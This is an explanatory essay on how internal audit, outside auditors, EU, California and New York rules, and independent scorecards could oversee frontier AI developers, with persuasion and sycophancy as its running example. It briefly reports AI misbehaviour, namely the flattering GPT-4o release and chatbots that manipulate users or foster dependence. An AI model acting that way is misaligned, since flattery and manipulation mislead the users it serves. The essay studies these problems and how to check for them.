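In the three lines model, internal audit checks whether everyone else's risk controls work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains why a board needs such a team as well as a CRO. Most directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The head of internal audit answers directly to the board and tells it how far to trust the CRO's report on the size of the risks.

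Schuett gives several reasons why a company's tests of its own models can mislead it. The company may not test for the right things, and laboratory results may not hold in everyday use. The people who run the tests have often built the model and want to release it. Before the flattering version of GPT-4o came out, an internal auditor who asked how OpenAI chose its release tests might well have noticed that none covered sycophancy.

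Internal audit could also receive concerns from staff. It is independent of their managers but still inside the company, so an employee could show auditors confidential material without disclosing it to outsiders. This might prevent some disputes like the one between OpenAI and the three researchers it fired in October 2026.

### What the auditors would examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three levels. The examples in the table apply these levels to persuasion.

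| Level | What auditors check | Example for persuasion | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests and safeguards show how it really behaves | Does the sycophancy test predict what happens in ordinary conversations? | Expensive, and the findings soon go out of date |
| The systems around it | Whether access controls, logs and monitoring work | Can an employee change the system prompt without review? | Cannot show how dangerous the model is |
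| Governance | Whether the right people decide, with the right information | Did the company release a model despite a failed test? | Can look sound while the technical controls fail |

Checking governance alone is not enough. The credit agency Equifax, for example, had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it failed to fix known software flaws, which attackers exploited in 2017.

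Gomez and colleagues list the evidence auditors would need, including the results of persuasion tests and records of where training data came from, so that auditors can trace a worrying answer back to its source. Auditors would read unredacted board minutes to see whether a release went ahead despite unresolved objections. They would also check that the company released the same model it tested. This matters for persuasion because an ordinary update can make a model more persuasive.

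Auditors usually examine a sample. Suppose a company makes 50 updates in a year, its staff skip the sycophancy test on five of them, and the auditors pick ten updates at random. The auditors have about a 69% chance of finding at least one skipped test. If the staff know in advance which ten the auditors will pick, that chance falls to almost zero.

Audits can also be too slow. Companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas about once a year, and a rapid review of something unexpected takes six to eight weeks. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Gomez and colleagues suggest automated, continuous auditing for the systems around a model, where it could catch events such as the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt. An annual audit would be more useful for finding out why nobody had been able to stop a bad release.

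### Where internal audit falls short

Schuett warns that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can find informal ways to influence it, and that its value depends on the people who do the work. Few people know both auditing and AI, and auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance. So even when a developer has an internal audit team, as listed companies normally do, the team may check revenue figures but never examine how a chatbot affects its users.

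Companies may also restrict what auditors can see, because the most useful evidence, such as a model's internal files, is also the most dangerous to leak. Gomez and colleagues recommend secure rooms and time-limited access. Where that is impossible, they want auditors to say openly that they can give only limited assurance. They favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists when necessary. An entirely internal team can seem to be checking its own work, while an outside firm that also sells the company advice has a conflict of interest.

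There is little evidence about how well internal audit works at AI companies, since Schuett could not identify a leading developer with an internal audit team. Research in other industries has linked internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger internal controls. But boards generally want to stop fraud, and they may be less interested in learning about flattery that keeps users coming back.

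Internal audit could expose safetywashing to the board, but the public would not normally see the report. A company could also set up an internal audit team mainly for appearances. Schuett expects the first developer to set up a team to get most of the publicity. He also acknowledges a worry from research on external audits that being seen to have an audit can matter more than its content.

### Outside auditors

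Outside auditors can be more independent, but they need access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify companies' safety claims and compare the companies' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would see confidential material, including training processes and records of decisions, and would interview staff.

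Their proposal fits persuasion better than most safety frameworks do. One of its four risk categories covers social effects such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, and another covers unintended behaviour. A chatbot that had gradually begun to flatter its users could fall under either, and no one would have to show that it might cause a catastrophe.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Current audits reach this level at most. At the second level, auditors see more of the company's confidential information and assess the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception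 by the company. Nobody can yet audit at the top two levels.

An auditor at the lowest level might confirm that a persuasive chatbot scores well on a sycophancy test, but would probably need to work at the second level to find out whether managers had dismissed an earlier, worse result. A company that advertised an audit without giving its level could therefore make a narrow check sound like a general approval.

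The company being audited usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for leniency, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the accountants who audit listed American companies. They accept that audits could still become a box-ticking exercise. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain business from the proposal.

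Existing promises fall well short of this. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures. If those procedures included a poor test for manipulation, the company could still pass the review as long as it ran the test on time. None of the 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

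### The EU's law and its voluntary code

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address large-scale risks. The European Commission counts harmful manipulation among these risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil this duty. Companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta, must satisfy the AI Office in some other way. If a signatory breaks its commitment to follow the Code, the Office can fine it only if it has also breached the Act.

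Under Commitment 8 of the Code, signatories say who in the company oversees, owns and monitors each large-scale risk, and give those people enough staff, money and computing power. They also make someone responsible for assurance, meaning evidence that the whole arrangement works, and the results go to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company can decide whether an internal audit team or someone else provides that evidence.

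Under Measure 8.3, signatories promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include leaders who explain the company's framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions about risk, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it. These are only examples, and a company could report just the flattering ones. The AI Office would learn more from asking about incentives, especially what earns a bonus, than from a survey score.

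The measure mainly concerns the people who manage large-scale risks. A product manager who decides how much weight to give thumbs-up data may not be one of them unless the company treats flattery as a possible form of harmful manipulation.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its capacity is limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Those staff have to cover manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

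Besides its requests about training data, the Office sent requests in August about security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq reports that some of the most advanced developers received them, although the Commission did not name the companies. A company risks a fine if its answer is misleading, so it has to be more careful than when it writes a blog post, but the public may never see the answer.

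### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most powerful models to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors and what internal governance practices ensure that it carries out its procedures. The law does not require a chief risk officer, an internal audit team or an outside audit. A company could comply with a fairly weak arrangement as long as it described it accurately and kept to it.

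The law also addresses safetywashing more directly than the Code does. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what would count as violating a framework. Punishing companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A promise to "consider user well-being," for example, is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to delay any model that agrees with more than 5% of users' mistakes. Since the law covers only catastrophic risks,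 a false claim about flattery would more likely fall under consumer protection law.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach by requiring developers to publish a framework and carry it out.

| Duty | Binding or a promise? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation (EU AI Act) | Binding | The AI Office |
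| Assign responsibility for risk and promote a healthy risk culture (EU Code) | A promise by signatories | Nobody directly, but the AI Office can consider it when judging compliance with the Act |
| Publish and follow a framework, including its internal governance (SB 53) | Binding, but the company writes most of the content | California's attorney general |
| Publish and follow a framework (RAISE Act) | Binding from 1 January 2027 | New York's attorney general |
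| Appoint a CRO or commission an audit of the whole company | A promise, where a company makes one | Usually nobody, unless it is part of a framework that the company must follow by law |

### Scoring what companies write

Outside researchers can compare the promises that companies publish. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, staff of the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework earned 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for partial treatment and 75% or more for thorough treatment. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked all the scores.

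Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies could promise much more by adopting what their competitors have already written. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best passages together would have scored 75%.

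| Criterion | Low scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| An executive risk officer | Eight companies at 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Risk culture | Eight at 10% or less | NVIDIA, 75% |
| Internal audit | Seven at 0% | Microsoft, 50% |

Anthropic earned its score for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, although the researchers could not tell whether this person makes decisions or challenges them. Cohere got 25% because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to its chief scientist, an arrangement that provides little independent oversight. NVIDIA scored well on safety culture because it described regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger.

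The main weakness of these scores is that they measure what companies wrote in their frameworks rather than what they do. OpenAI received 0% for a risk officer even though it has had a Head of Preparedness, because its framework did not describe an equivalent post. Amazon and Meta received 0% for internal audit. Internal audit teams are standard at listed companies, so the two frameworks may not have connected those teams with AI risk. xAI received 50% for risk culture, partly for saying that it might survey its employees. Seven months later, another assessment found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

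The researchers admit that a company could also score well by describing a process that works badly. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning for each score, so readers can check for favouritism, but a rater with no such connection would be more convincing.

A company could raise its score by improving the writing in its published framework. This would still have some value under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Where no such law applies, a higher score may show only that the company has learned what the raters look for.

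### The AI Safety Index

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the frameworks. Its July edition assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, and the published grades are averages. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute's summary shows grades from B to F in governance and accountability, with four companies receiving an F.

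The panel's recommendations are more informative than its grades. It wanted Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits, because it was unclear who could stop a release without the agreement of the company's leaders. It urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisory group. Meta's written whistleblower policy was reasonable, but the company had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company, which a review of the policy alone would have missed.

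The Index depends on expert judgement, and each expert decides how much weight to give the evidence. The individual grades are secret, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, which may influence what it chooses to measure. The overall grade covers many topics, from weapons tests to military contracts, so a company could raise its grade while its chatbot became more manipulative.

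### Whether companies keep their promises

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. The 12 companies that SaferAI scored had done so by late 2025, but six others had not, including Mistral and Inflection AI. Publishing a framework did not ensure that a company followed it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A draft of the framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published the month after Grok 4's release, no longer contained them.

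Deleting a threshold after a model has crossed it seems worse than openly breaking a promise, because anyone who reads only the final version of the framework will find no breach. A company can have good reasons for a change, such as learning that a test does not work, but outsiders can judge those reasons only if it keeps the old versions available and explains what it changed. OpenAI only partly explained the change when it dropped persuasion from its framework.

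The institute's December 2025 Index concluded that companies' practices fell short of their public commitments (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Companies can truthfully report that they meet all their current commitments even after withdrawing earlier ones.

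Promises are easier to check when they are specific. The software developer Simon Willison found a gap in Grok's published system prompts without an audit or special access, because xAI had made a promise that anyone could compare with its own statements. For persuasion, an AI developer could promise to publish, with every update, the share of test conversations in which the model agreed with a user's mistake, along with enough of the test for others to repeat it.
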